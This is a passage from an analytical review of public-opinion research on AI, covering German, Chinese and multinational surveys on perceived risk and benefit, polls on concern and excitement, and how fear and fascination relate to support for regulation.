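The largest direct comparison for AI comes from Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at RWTH Aachen University gave 1,100 people short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value (how positive or negative the development would be). About 230 people rated each statement. The table gives some of the averages, on scales from −100 to 100.

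| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| escapes human control | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 17.6 | 49.0 | 4.8 | −22.3 |
| creates valuable works of art | 14.8 | −11.2 | −37.6 | −16.0 |
| learns faster than humans | 60.5 | 34.6 | 21.6 | −3.6 |
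| is humorous | −18.0 | −22.5 | −6.9 | 9.6 |
| stops crime | −5.6 | 15.3 | 25.1 | 11.5 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| improves our health | 19.7 | 5.2 | 31.1 | 23.8 |

Participants gave only 16 of the 71 statements a positive average value. They thought it somewhat more likely than not that humans would lose control of AI, and ranked this eighth for risk. They rated AI that destroys humanity as less risky than AI that decides on hiring and firing (58.0), probably because extinction seemed unlikely to them or was hard to think of as a personal risk. These ratings are quick reactions to a phrase, not careful estimates of harm.

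Statements with higher average risk ratings tended to have lower average benefit ratings (r = −.52). This correlation compares statements about possible futures, so it doesn't show whether people who see more benefit in AI also see less risk.

To compare people, the researchers averaged each participant's ratings over the 15 statements that person saw. Among these 1,100 Germans, those who saw more benefit in AI's future generally saw less risk in it (r = −.64). A small part of this correlation across people is due to chance, because some participants happened to get a grimmer set of statements.

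Older participants saw more risk and less benefit, while participants who felt more capable of using AI saw less risk and more benefit. But age, gender and readiness for technology and AI together explained only 6 percent of the variance in perceived risk and 10 percent in perceived benefit, which is too little to account for the correlation of −.64 between the two.

The correlation between perceived risk and benefit across technologies could easily have had the opposite sign from the correlation across people. If everyone agreed that powerful AI is both riskier and more useful than a spelling checker, but some people were gloomier than others about all AI, perceived risk would rise with perceived benefit across technologies, even though people who saw more benefit would tend to see less risk.

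The researchers also used perceived risk and benefit to predict the overall value of each statement. They report β = −.504 for risk and +.710 for benefit, and the two together explained 96.4 percent of the variance. Their published correlations imply slightly smaller standardised coefficients, about −.45 and +.67, but benefit has the greater weight in both versions. The percentage is so high partly because of averaging, as with the hazard maps. Risk and benefit did not interact significantly, so a given amount of perceived risk lowered a statement's value by about as much whether people thought the development useful or useless.

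This analysis treats value as the result of judgments about risk and benefit, whereas the affect heuristic holds that liking comes first and shapes those judgments. A regression on answers collected at the same time can't show which comes first.

The correlations are consistent with the heuristic. If a general liking for AI were the only thing connecting risk and benefit, the correlation between them would equal the product of their separate correlations with value. Across people, value correlates −.71 with risk and .87 with benefit. The product is −.62, close to the actual −.64. (The researchers elsewhere report −.75 for risk, which makes little difference.) A single favourable or unfavourable attitude toward AI could therefore account for nearly the whole relationship.

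The fit is worse across statements, where the product is −.72 but the actual correlation is −.52. When people valued two developments about equally, they tended to see the riskier one as more beneficial too. For example, they felt much the same about AI that tells jokes and AI that prevents crimes, but thought crime prevention was riskier and more useful. People seem able to recognise a trade-off between risk and benefit when they compare particular uses of AI, even if their general attitude affects how they rate all of them.

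### Germany and China

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), the same Aachen researchers gave the 71 statements to 60 people from China and 52 from Germany. They recruited the participants through their own social networks, and the sample was mostly young and well educated.

The Chinese participants saw less risk in AI than the Germans (an average of 3.5 against 18.4) and more benefit (21.5 against 7.1). Within each country, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −.50 in China and −.34 in Germany, where it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052). With samples of this size, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

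Brauner and colleagues focus more on how people combine the two judgments. Perceived risk and benefit had nearly equal weight in the Chinese participants' overall evaluations (β = −.463 and +.484), while the Germans gave much more weight to benefit (β = −.337 and +.715). This might be a real cultural difference, but only about a dozen people per country rated each statement. For example, every German who rated the statement about AI knowing their secrets chose the worst possible value, so its average was −100, compared with −45.7 in the larger German survey. The study is stronger evidence that the inverse relationship exists outside Germany than that its form differs between the two countries.

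### Asking about risks and benefits separately

The German and Chinese participants judged the risk and the benefit of the same event, one after the other. When other researchers ask about general risks and general benefits in separate lists, the relationship between the two looks much weaker.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people early in 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements about AI's benefits and four about its risks. The benefit statements covered economic growth, government planning, communication between parties and voters, and help with threats to humanity's existence. The risk statements covered unemployment, loss of control over our lives, manipulation of voters, and AI as a threat to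 humanity's existence. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes an earlier survey of 1,850 people that used similar lists, with five statements each.

In Jungherr and colleagues' study, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit can't be stronger than about .39 in either direction, well short of the −.64 in the German survey. This limit follows from the variance inflation factor they publish for perceived risk, 1.18, which means that the other predictors combined, including perceived benefit, account for only about 15 percent of its variance.

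The averages also suggest that people don't treat the lists as opposites. British respondents averaged 4.37 for benefits and 5.39 for risks, Germans 4.25 and 4.91, and Chinese respondents 5.24 and 4.56. All six averages are above the midpoint of 4, although they don't show how many individuals agreed strongly with both lists.

The survey statements explain some of the difference. An AI that helps parties communicate with voters could also help them manipulate voters, so people who think AI is persuasive have reason to agree with both statements, and people who think it is mostly hype have reason to reject both. Beliefs about how powerful AI is will therefore raise the correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk, while liking or disliking AI lowers it. People had less opportunity to express beliefs about AI's power in the German survey, because each statement specified what AI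 would be able to do.

If perceived risk were just the reverse of perceived benefit, the two should also predict opposite views on policy. Jungherr and colleagues tested this with six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents rated how appropriate each use was on a seven-point scale. The analysis controlled for their views on military force, the morality of autonomous weapons, the international order and the major powers, as well as their age, gender and education.

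Support was 0.63 points higher for each standard deviation of perceived benefit, the strongest relationship in the model. It was also 0.13 points higher for each standard deviation of perceived risk, although the researchers had predicted it would be lower. They call both figures β but standardised only the predictors; standardising support as well gives roughly .49 for benefit and .10 for risk. Even for the fully autonomous weapon, the least popular use in every country, people who saw more risk in AI were somewhat more supportive (0.19 points).

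Jungherr and colleagues offer several explanations. People who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it before a rival does. High risk scores may also reflect a belief that AI matters a great deal, for good and ill. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it can't rule out that some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. The researchers removed respondents who gave the same answer to every item on a page, but milder cases would remain. They had also predicted that people with more confidence in the international order would be less supportive of military AI, but this relationship was positive too, at 0.13 points. Two unexpected positive results of the same size, both from lists where agreeing always raises the score, make a general habit of agreeing more plausible.

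The coefficient for risk is small, so it's weak evidence that worry makes people favour military AI. The results better support the conclusion that people who perceive high risk aren't necessarily opposed. A survey that measured only one general attitude toward AI would not show this.

### Does feeling drive the judgments?

A negative correlation between risk and benefit can arise without the affect heuristic. Some AI developments are all risk and no benefit. Few people could name an advantage of criminals misusing AI, for example, and a list with many such statements will produce a negative correlation across statements even if people answer without emotion. The Aachen researchers acknowledge that their choice of topics may have influenced the results in this way.

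Finucane and colleagues argued that among technologies in actual use, risk and benefit should, if anything, be positively correlated, because society bans things that are dangerous and useless. A negative correlation would then need a psychological explanation. This argument is reasonable for natural gas or X-rays, but it doesn't apply to imagined futures, because society hasn't had a chance to ban any of them.

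How people habitually use rating scales can also create or hide the relationship. The Aachen researchers list their scales as running from low risk to high risk, from useful to useless, and from positive to negative. If the scales appeared in that order on screen, a person who habitually chose answers toward the right would rate AI as risky, useless and bad even without holding those views. That would make the correlation across people too negative. It would barely affect the correlation across statements, because averaging over hundreds of raters largely cancels out such habits. In the nine-country survey, a habit of agreeing would raise both scores and make the correlation too positive. The true correlation across people may well lie between the two studies' results.

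Even if the link between the two judgments is real, feeling may not be the cause. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found the inverse relationship among both AI experts and the public, and raised the possibility that people align the two judgments because conflicting views are uncomfortable. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply understand "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

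The experiments with paragraphs about nuclear power answer some of these objections. They compared the same people's ratings before and after reading, so neither a fixed way of using the scale nor existing differences between people can explain why the unmentioned attribute changed. But the readers could also have reasoned from what they read. Someone who reads that federal regulators watch over every nuclear plant might reasonably conclude that the government considers nuclear power beneficial enough to justify the oversight. Efendic and colleagues accept that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feeling was responsible. The time-pressure experiment is open to a similar objection, since hurried people could be using any simple rule, including the rule that risky things are bad.

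A better test would change how people feel without telling them anything about risks or benefits. Efendic and colleagues mention a 2006 study by Keller and others in which photographs of houses in flooded regions made people see more risk. A version for AI could pair neutral descriptions of a system with pleasant or unpleasant images. Some participants would then rate its risks and others its benefits, so that nobody could adjust one answer to match the other. If the unpleasant images made AI seem both more dangerous and less useful, feeling would be the most likely cause. No experiment found so far has done this with AI.

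## How many people are both excited and afraid?

In the United States, probably between 15 and 35 percent of adults are both excited and concerned about AI. It's hard to be more precise, because most pollsters either make people weigh one feeling against the other or don't ask about feelings at all. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions and found that the vast majority were about people's beliefs. Pollsters who do ask about feelings usually ask about concern, nervousness or anxiety, and rarely use the word "afraid".

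### Pew's question about concern and excitement

In the best-known survey question on this, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Its report *How People Around the World View AI*, published in October 2025, covers 25 countries. The median share of adults across those countries was 42 percent for equally concerned and excited, 34 percent for more concerned, and 16 percent for more excited. Pew takes the median separately for each answer, so the three figures needn't add up to 100. "Equally" was the most common answer in 15 countries, and "more excited" was the most common answer in none.

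Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. In most countries older people were more concerned than younger ones. The gap was especially wide in Greece, where 59 percent of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18 percent of those under 35. In Britain, 47 percent of women and 32 percent of men were mainly concerned. People who had heard a lot about AI were often more excited about it. Among South Koreans, 39 percent of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. Pew has since surveyed 37 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern has grown in some of them and is especially widespread in rich ones.

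Pew Research Center has asked Americans the question since 2021. The table gives the percentages from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

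Almost all the change came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular. The "equally" group shrank by ten points and the excited group by five, while the concerned group grew by fourteen. These totals don't show who changed their minds, but the simplest explanation is that many people with mixed feelings became mainly concerned. American opinion on this question has barely moved since, although AI has changed a great deal.

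### Who chooses the middle answer?

The 37 percent of Americans who told Pew they were "equally concerned and excited" about AI may not all be ambivalent, because the question has no option for people who feel neither. The questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026) varies the order of the first two answers but always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. Only 1 percent of respondents gave no answer. Someone who hardly cares about AI can truthfully choose "equally", since their concern and excitement are both close to zero.

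Suppose instead that people rate their positive feelings (P) and their negative feelings (N) separately, from 1 to 7. The standard formula for ambivalence is then

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The score is the average strength of the two feelings minus the gap between them. A person scores high only if both feelings are strong and about equally strong. The table shows some examples.

| Positive (P) | Negative (N) | Average strength | Gap | Ambivalence |
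|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The person who scores 6 for excitement and 5 for concern is more ambivalent than the one who scores 3 for both. If they took Pew's question literally, however, the first would have to choose "more excited than concerned" and only the second would choose "equally". Pew's middle group therefore includes some indifferent people and leaves out some who have very mixed feelings, so the share of ambivalent Americans could be above or below 37 percent. The difference may matter for policy, because people who are both thrilled and alarmed have a reason to want safeguards that indifferent people lack.

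The formula gives someone who scores 3 and 3 a higher ambivalence score than someone who scores 7 and 4, even though the second person feels both things more strongly. This happens because the formula is equivalent to one and a half times the weaker feeling minus half the stronger one. If a person's fear stays at 4 while their excitement rises from 4 to 7, their ambivalence falls from 4 to 2.5. That makes sense if ambivalence means being torn, since people are less torn when one feeling is clearly stronger. But researchers who want to identify people who feel both strongly should look at the two ratings as well as the combined score.

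### Polls that allow both answers

In 2023 The Verge, a technology news site, polled 2,000 American adults with its parent company, Vox Media, and separately counted the two groups that Pew's question combines. According to HealthExec's *Anxiety edging out excitement over our AI-everywhere future*, 29 percent were anxious about AI, 21 percent excited, 32 percent both, and 18 percent neither. The poll dates from ChatGPT's first year, so it isn't a guide to current opinion, but it shows how mixed a middle group can be. Half of the respondents felt both emotions or neither, and more than a third of that half felt neither.

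Excited people were about as likely to be anxious as everyone else. Overall, 61 percent of respondents were anxious (29 + 32) and 53 percent were excited (21 + 32). If the two feelings were unrelated, we would expect 32 percent of people to have both (0.61 × 0.53) and 18 percent to have neither (0.39 × 0.47), which matches the poll. If a general liking or disliking of AI governed both feelings, we would expect fewer people to have both. The answers don't show how strong either feeling was, though, so a link might appear among people who feel strongly.

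More recent polls usually give only a total for each feeling, but the totals still limit how large or small the overlap can be. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a March 2026 survey of 1,397 American adults, reports more concern than excitement. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* reports that 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35 percent were very or somewhat excited. If Quinnipiac put both questions to everyone, at least 15 percent must have been both excited and concerned, because only 20 percent were not concerned. At most, all 35 percent were both. If the feelings were still as unrelated as they were in the Verge poll, the figure would be 28 percent.

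The same totals mean that at least 43 percent of excited Americans were also concerned (15 out of 35). A much smaller share of concerned Americans were also excited, at most 44 percent (35 out of 80), so most felt concern without excitement.

The polling company Ipsos also asks separately, in its yearly AI Monitor, whether products and services that use AI make people excited and whether they make them nervous. The averages across roughly 30 countries have hardly changed for three years. Ipsos (2024) found 53 percent excited and 50 percent nervous, and Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, from 2025, reports 52 and 53 percent. The 2025 figures imply that, on average, between 5 and 52 percent of respondents were both excited and nervous.

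Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) again reports nearly equal numbers of excited and nervous people across 32 countries, and adds that many of them are the same people. The even split alone would not show this, since half the world could be excited and the other half nervous. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62 percent of people in Britain are nervous and 29 percent are excited, so up to 29 percent could be both.

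### How other wordings change the result

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys for the research publication Our World in Data. All five used random samples; Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for. In every survey, more people had a negative view than a positive one, but the size of the positive group depended heavily on the answers available. In Pew's survey, which has a middle answer, only 9 percent were mainly excited. In Quinnipiac's March poll, which had no middle answer, 34 percent expected AI to do more good than harm. The negative shares were almost the same, at 52 percent in Pew's survey and 55 percent in Quinnipiac's.

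This might mean that people who choose the middle answer lean in favor of AI when they have to pick a side. But Pew asked about feelings, while Quinnipiac asked about good and harm. Another survey also fits the pattern less well. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that when Americans could call AI's present impact on society mixed, a majority did, while 35 percent called it negative and 10 percent positive. Someone can be mainly worried about AI and still think its effects so far have been mixed, so the word "mixed" may attract worried people who would not say they are equally excited.

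The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, with separate answers for people who had mixed views of AI and people who weren't sure. Overall, 42 percent were negative about AI, 17 percent were positive, 32 percent were equally positive and negative, and 9 percent weren't sure. The answers varied with how much people used AI.

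| | Positive | Equal | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 23% | 38% | 34% | 5% |
| Light users | 15% | 31% | 47% | 8% |
| Non-users | 11% | 20% | 46% | 23% |

Heavy users were almost twice as likely as non-users to choose "equal", but nearly a quarter of non-users weren't sure, and some of them would presumably have chosen "equal" without that option. Heavy users were also more positive than non-users, though more of them were still negative than positive. This suggests that people don't simply come to like AI by using it a lot, though people who already liked it may have been more likely to become heavy users.

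The Annenberg results differ from Pew's on age. Americans under 30 were the most negative group (53 percent), and those 65 and over were the least negative (32 percent). The youngest group included only 222 people, but the gap is too large to be sampling error alone. Young people may have become more negative about AI since Pew's 2025 survey, or they may be more willing to call AI bad than to say it concerns them.

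Gallup, another American polling company, surveyed 37 countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern globally, though worry is high in Western countries. Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict Pew's finding that "more excited" was not the most common answer anywhere. Where "equally" is the most common answer, mainly excited people can still outnumber mainly concerned ones, and many people in the middle may call their feelings positive if asked differently.

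### Human survival and the pace of AI

Some poll results that sound like evidence of fear measure concern instead. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 73 percent of Americans are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another 25 percent are not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll's question is one of the few about advanced AI rather than today's products.

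But a person can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely and seldom worrying about it. The result is also hard to compare with the 2023 polling, in which about 17 percent of people picked AI or robots as a likely cause of extinction, because Quinnipiac asked about AI alone and about concern over a possibility rather than likely causes. Opinion had probably also shifted by the time of the Quinnipiac poll, which followed prominent warnings about rogue AI agents. Even so, 52 percent of its respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

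In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 Americans about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought it was too fast, 8 percent too slow, and roughly a quarter about right. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76 versus 54 percent). The question was about pace, so the answers don't show how many people are afraid. Someone who is delighted by AI's medical uses and someone who wants nothing to do with AI could both say it is moving too fast.

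### Curiosity and discomfort with ambiguity

None of these polls measures curiosity, but one study comes closer by measuring how people generally feel about things that are new, complicated or unclear. In *Associating attitudes towards AI and ambiguity* (Hitsuwari and Takano, 2025), 554 Japanese participants completed one questionnaire about AI and another about ambiguity. The AI questionnaire has two parts. "Acceptance" covers trusting AI and expecting it to benefit humankind. "Fear" covers fearing AI, expecting it to destroy humankind, and expecting it to cause many job losses, so it combines an emotion with two beliefs.

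The ambiguity questionnaire measures three traits. The need for complexity and novelty is an enjoyment of things that are unfamiliar and hard to work out, which makes it the closest of the three to curiosity. Discomfort with ambiguity is a dislike of unclear situations. Absolutism is a preference for seeing things in black and white.

Hitsuwari and Takano used all three traits to predict each attitude to AI, holding the other attitude fixed. Participants who liked complexity and novelty accepted AI slightly more (β = 0.11), but this trait had almost no relation to fear. Those who were uncomfortable with ambiguity feared AI more (β = 0.23), and their discomfort had almost no relation to acceptance.

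People who scored higher on absolutism, or black-and-white thinking, were both more accepting of AI (β = 0.21) and more afraid of it (β = 0.32). This is surprising, because we might expect them to be either accepting or afraid. A general habit of agreeing with survey statements could explain the result, but it should also have produced a link between absolutism and the need for novelty, and there was none. Black-and-white thinkers may instead form firmer opinions about both the good and the bad in AI.

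After controlling for the three traits, the correlation between acceptance and fear was −.38, so they shared only about 14 percent of their variance and were not simply opposites. The negative correlation contrasts with the Verge poll, in which excitement and anxiety were unrelated. Acceptance in the Japanese study consists of trust and expected benefit, and it's harder to trust something you fear than to be excited by it. The traits were also weak predictors, explaining only 10 percent of the variance in acceptance and 13 percent in fear, even with the other attitude included. The study did not measure curiosity about AI, which is different from enjoying novelty in general.

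### Fear of AI in six occupations

Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries for *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024). Participants watched a one-minute video explaining AI, then rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (over 64 points each) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (under 53). AI judges were the most or second-most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second-least feared in 17. To check whether the differences between countries were due to chance, the researchers created 20 artificial countries by drawing people at random from the whole sample. Average fear varied far more among the real countries than among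 the artificial ones. But it was not significantly related to national wealth, religiosity, individualism or any other country characteristic they tested.

Dreksler and colleagues report that people in India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States or Britain. Many Indians may be both hopeful and afraid, but people in some countries also tend to choose higher numbers on any scale, which would inflate both results. Dong and colleagues measured fear but not excitement, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

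To explain the fear, the researchers predicted that people would fear AI more in a job whose requirements they thought it couldn't meet. Participants rated to what extent each occupation requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and imagination, and to what extent AI could ever have them. Fear was about one point lower on the 100-point scale for each requirement that a participant thought AI could meet.

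That effect is tiny, explaining only 0.4 percent of the variance in individual fear ratings, though it explains 40 percent of the variance among the averages for each occupation in each country. As with the hazard maps, averaging makes a weak predictor of individual opinion look strong. The explanation also fails in China, Japan and Turkey, the three least fearful countries, and predicts much less fear of AI judges than people report. Something else about AI judges must bother people, perhaps the power a court has over their lives.

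Participants also guessed how afraid most people in their country were. They mostly assumed that others felt as they did and then added a little, so the share of guesses that were too high ranged from 51 percent in China to 64 percent in Nigeria. In South Korea and Britain, the researchers offered half the participants a reward for accurate guesses, but the reward made no significant difference.

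## Do fear and fascination go with more or less support for regulation?

People who think AI is dangerous tend to want more regulation of it. Positive feelings about AI make less difference, and in some surveys almost none. We have found no study that tests whether fear and fascination together have an effect that neither has alone. For people who feel both strongly, we can only add the two separate estimates, and the sum may be inaccurate.

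Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys that measured attitudes and policy views at the same time. Such surveys can't show that fear causes people to want regulation. Showing that would require experiments that change how people feel.

### A model with two feelings

Suppose researchers measure each person's fear and fascination separately and score both in standard deviations from the average, so that an average person gets 0 on each. They could then relate the two feelings to support for regulation with this equation:

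support = a + b₁·fear + b₂·fascination + b₃·(fear × fascination)

The constant a is the support of someone with average fear and fascination. The coefficient b₁ is the change in support that goes with one more standard deviation of fear, for someone of average fascination, and b₂ is the change that goes with one more standard deviation of fascination, for someone of average fear. The coefficient b₃ is the interaction between the two feelings. Each of the three coefficients could be positive or negative.

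| Sign | What it would mean | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ positive | Fearful people want more regulation | They want protection |
| b₁ negative | Fearful people want less regulation | They want their own country to get powerful AI before a rival does |
| b₂ positive | Fascinated people want more regulation | They expect AI to matter a great deal and want it handled well |
| b₂ negative | Fascinated people want less regulation | Rules might delay something they look forward to |
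| b₃ positive | Fear adds more support among fascinated people | They believe AI will be powerful, so their fears seem more urgent |
| b₃ negative | Fear adds less support among fascinated people | They accept some danger as the price of progress |

The effect of fear on a person's support for regulation is b₁ + b₃ × fascination. If b₁ is .30 and b₃ is .10, one more standard deviation of fear adds .40 to support for someone one standard deviation above average in fascination, but only .20 for someone one standard deviation below.

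For a person one standard deviation above average on both feelings, support is a + b₁ + b₂ + b₃. Such a person can want more regulation than average even if fascination lowers support, as long as fear raises it by more.

### A worked example from Germany

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, come closest to measuring both feelings alongside views on regulation. They surveyed 1,692 members of a German online panel, then another 2,464. Participants completed the General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale, which scores positive and negative attitudes separately, and rated how much they agreed that the government should regulate AI more strictly.

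The two scores measure fascination and fear imperfectly. The positive statements include "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" and one about being impressed by what AI can do, but most are about its usefulness. The negative statements include one about shivering with discomfort at the thought of AI's future uses, but others express beliefs, such as that AI makes many errors.

In the first sample, wanting stricter regulation correlated −.20 with positive attitudes and .28 with negative attitudes. The two attitudes correlated −.45 with each other, so some of each correlation with regulation may really be due to the other attitude. A standard formula separates them:

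β for negative attitudes = (.28 − (−.20 × −.45)) / (1 − .45²) = .19 / .80 = .24

β for positive attitudes = (−.20 − (.28 × −.45)) / (1 − .45²) = −.074 / .80 = −.09

If there is no interaction, someone one standard deviation above average in both fear and fascination should be about .15 standard deviations above average in support for stricter regulation (.24 − .09). That is a small difference, roughly the gap between the 50th and 56th percentiles of support.

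The results differ somewhat in the second sample, where the correlations were −.14 for positive attitudes, .31 for negative attitudes, and −.50 between the two. These give coefficients of .02 for positive attitudes and .32 for negative attitudes, so positive attitudes made practically no difference among people with equally negative ones. Someone high on both would be about .34 above average.

Participants also rated whether the government should take responsibility for ensuring that AI benefits everyone. The table applies the same calculation to both statements.

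| Statement | Sample | β, negative attitudes | β, positive attitudes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | First | .24 | −.09 | .15 |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | Second | .32 | .02 | .34 |
| The government should ensure AI benefits everyone | First | −.02 | .22 | .20 |
| The government should ensure AI benefits everyone | Second | .13 | .39 | .52 |

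People who like AI were clearly more likely than others to want the government to spread AI's benefits. They did not oppose government involvement in general, and the sign of b₂ seems to depend on what researchers ask about. Answers to the regulation statements were so weakly related that Hemesath and Tepe did not combine them into a single score.

Support for stricter rules also reflects more than dislike of AI. Hemesath and Tepe showed participants the results of an imaginary evaluation. In one version, human clerks handling parking permits had 348 satisfied customers and 98 dissatisfied ones, while an AI system had 202 and 41. The AI did better (83 percent satisfied against 78), but readers had to work out the proportions to know that. Participants were over 20 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the right answer clashed strongly with their attitudes to AI than when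 the table used neutral labels. Their views on regulation hardly affected their answers about parking permits, though they had some effect when the AI predicted which prisoners would reoffend. If support for regulation were mainly a sign of disliking AI, it should have biased answers in much the same way.

### What an additive sum leaves out

The sum of .15 assumes that b₃ is zero. Pairwise correlations can't test this assumption, because an interaction involves all three variables at once. The table uses the coefficients from the first German sample to show how much a nonzero b₃ could matter. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below average, and the figures are differences from someone who is average on both fear and fascination.

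| Negative attitudes | Positive attitudes | b₃ = −.10 | b₃ = 0 | b₃ = .10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | .05 | .15 | .25 |
| High | Low | .43 | .33 | .23 |
| Low | High | −.23 | −.33 | −.43 |
| Low | Low | −.25 | −.15 | −.05 |

If attitudes follow bell curves, all three columns fit the published correlations equally well, but they differ widely in how much people with mixed feelings support stricter regulation. These people support it more than anyone else if the interaction is modestly positive, and are close to average if it is equally modest but negative.

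People with very strong feelings of both kinds are rare on these scales. Given a correlation of −.45, about 18 percent of people would be above average on both, but only about one in 200 would be at least one standard deviation above on both. In the first sample, that would be eight or nine people.

Researchers could still estimate the interaction, since people with other combinations of attitudes also provide information about it. With 1,692 participants, they would have a good chance of detecting a b₃ of about .06. Hemesath and Tepe have made their data public, so this would not require a new survey.

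### Perceived risk, slowdowns and bans

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) looked at stronger measures, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. The survey asked about slowing AI development and about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentient AI. On average, participants leaned slightly towards supporting both slowdowns (4.79 on a 1–7 scale) and bans (4.71).

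The survey measured perceived risk, not fear. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States, and future generations. Agreement was lowest for extinction (3.86) and highest for harm to future generations (5.07).

The table gives the standardised coefficients from an analysis that also held age, gender, race, income, education, politics and familiarity with AI fixed.

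| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | .49 | .59 |
| Trust in AI | −.18 | −.16 |
| Trust in government | .16 | .12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −.14 | .05 (could be chance) |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. Demographics and familiarity with AI explained only 6 to 8 percent of the variance in support. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to between 20 and 28 percent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent for both policies. These figures describe variation between individuals, so averaging doesn't inflate them as it does the figures in the hazard maps.

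The coefficients are about twice as large as the German ones for negative attitudes. One reason is that Bullock and colleagues averaged three questions for each policy, which cancels out some careless answers, whereas the German result depends on a single statement. Another is that the American questions about risk and policy are closely connected, since someone who thinks AI will probably cause human extinction has an obvious reason to want it banned.

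A habit of agreeing with statements could also strengthen the link, especially for bans, where agreeing always meant more support. For one of the slowdown statements, agreeing meant less support. But this habit can't be the main explanation. The questions about trust in AI had the same format, so a strong habit of agreeing would have pushed the correlation between trust and perceived risk upwards, yet that correlation was −.43.

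Bullock and colleagues did not measure fascination. Their closest measure was trust in AI, an average of how far people trusted chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. It is a poor substitute, since people can be fascinated by a machine they don't trust. Assuming no interaction between perceived risk and trust, which the researchers did not test, someone one standard deviation above average on both would be .31 above average in support for slowing AI and .43 above average in support for bans. On that assumption, perceived risk outweighs trust for both policies.

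Trust in AI predicted less support for slowdowns (coefficient −.37) and bans (−.39), but accounting for perceived risk removed more than half of this apparent effect. People who trust AI seem to oppose restrictions largely because they think it is less dangerous, as the affect heuristic would predict. It's also possible that people first decide how dangerous AI is and trust it accordingly.

### Seven countries

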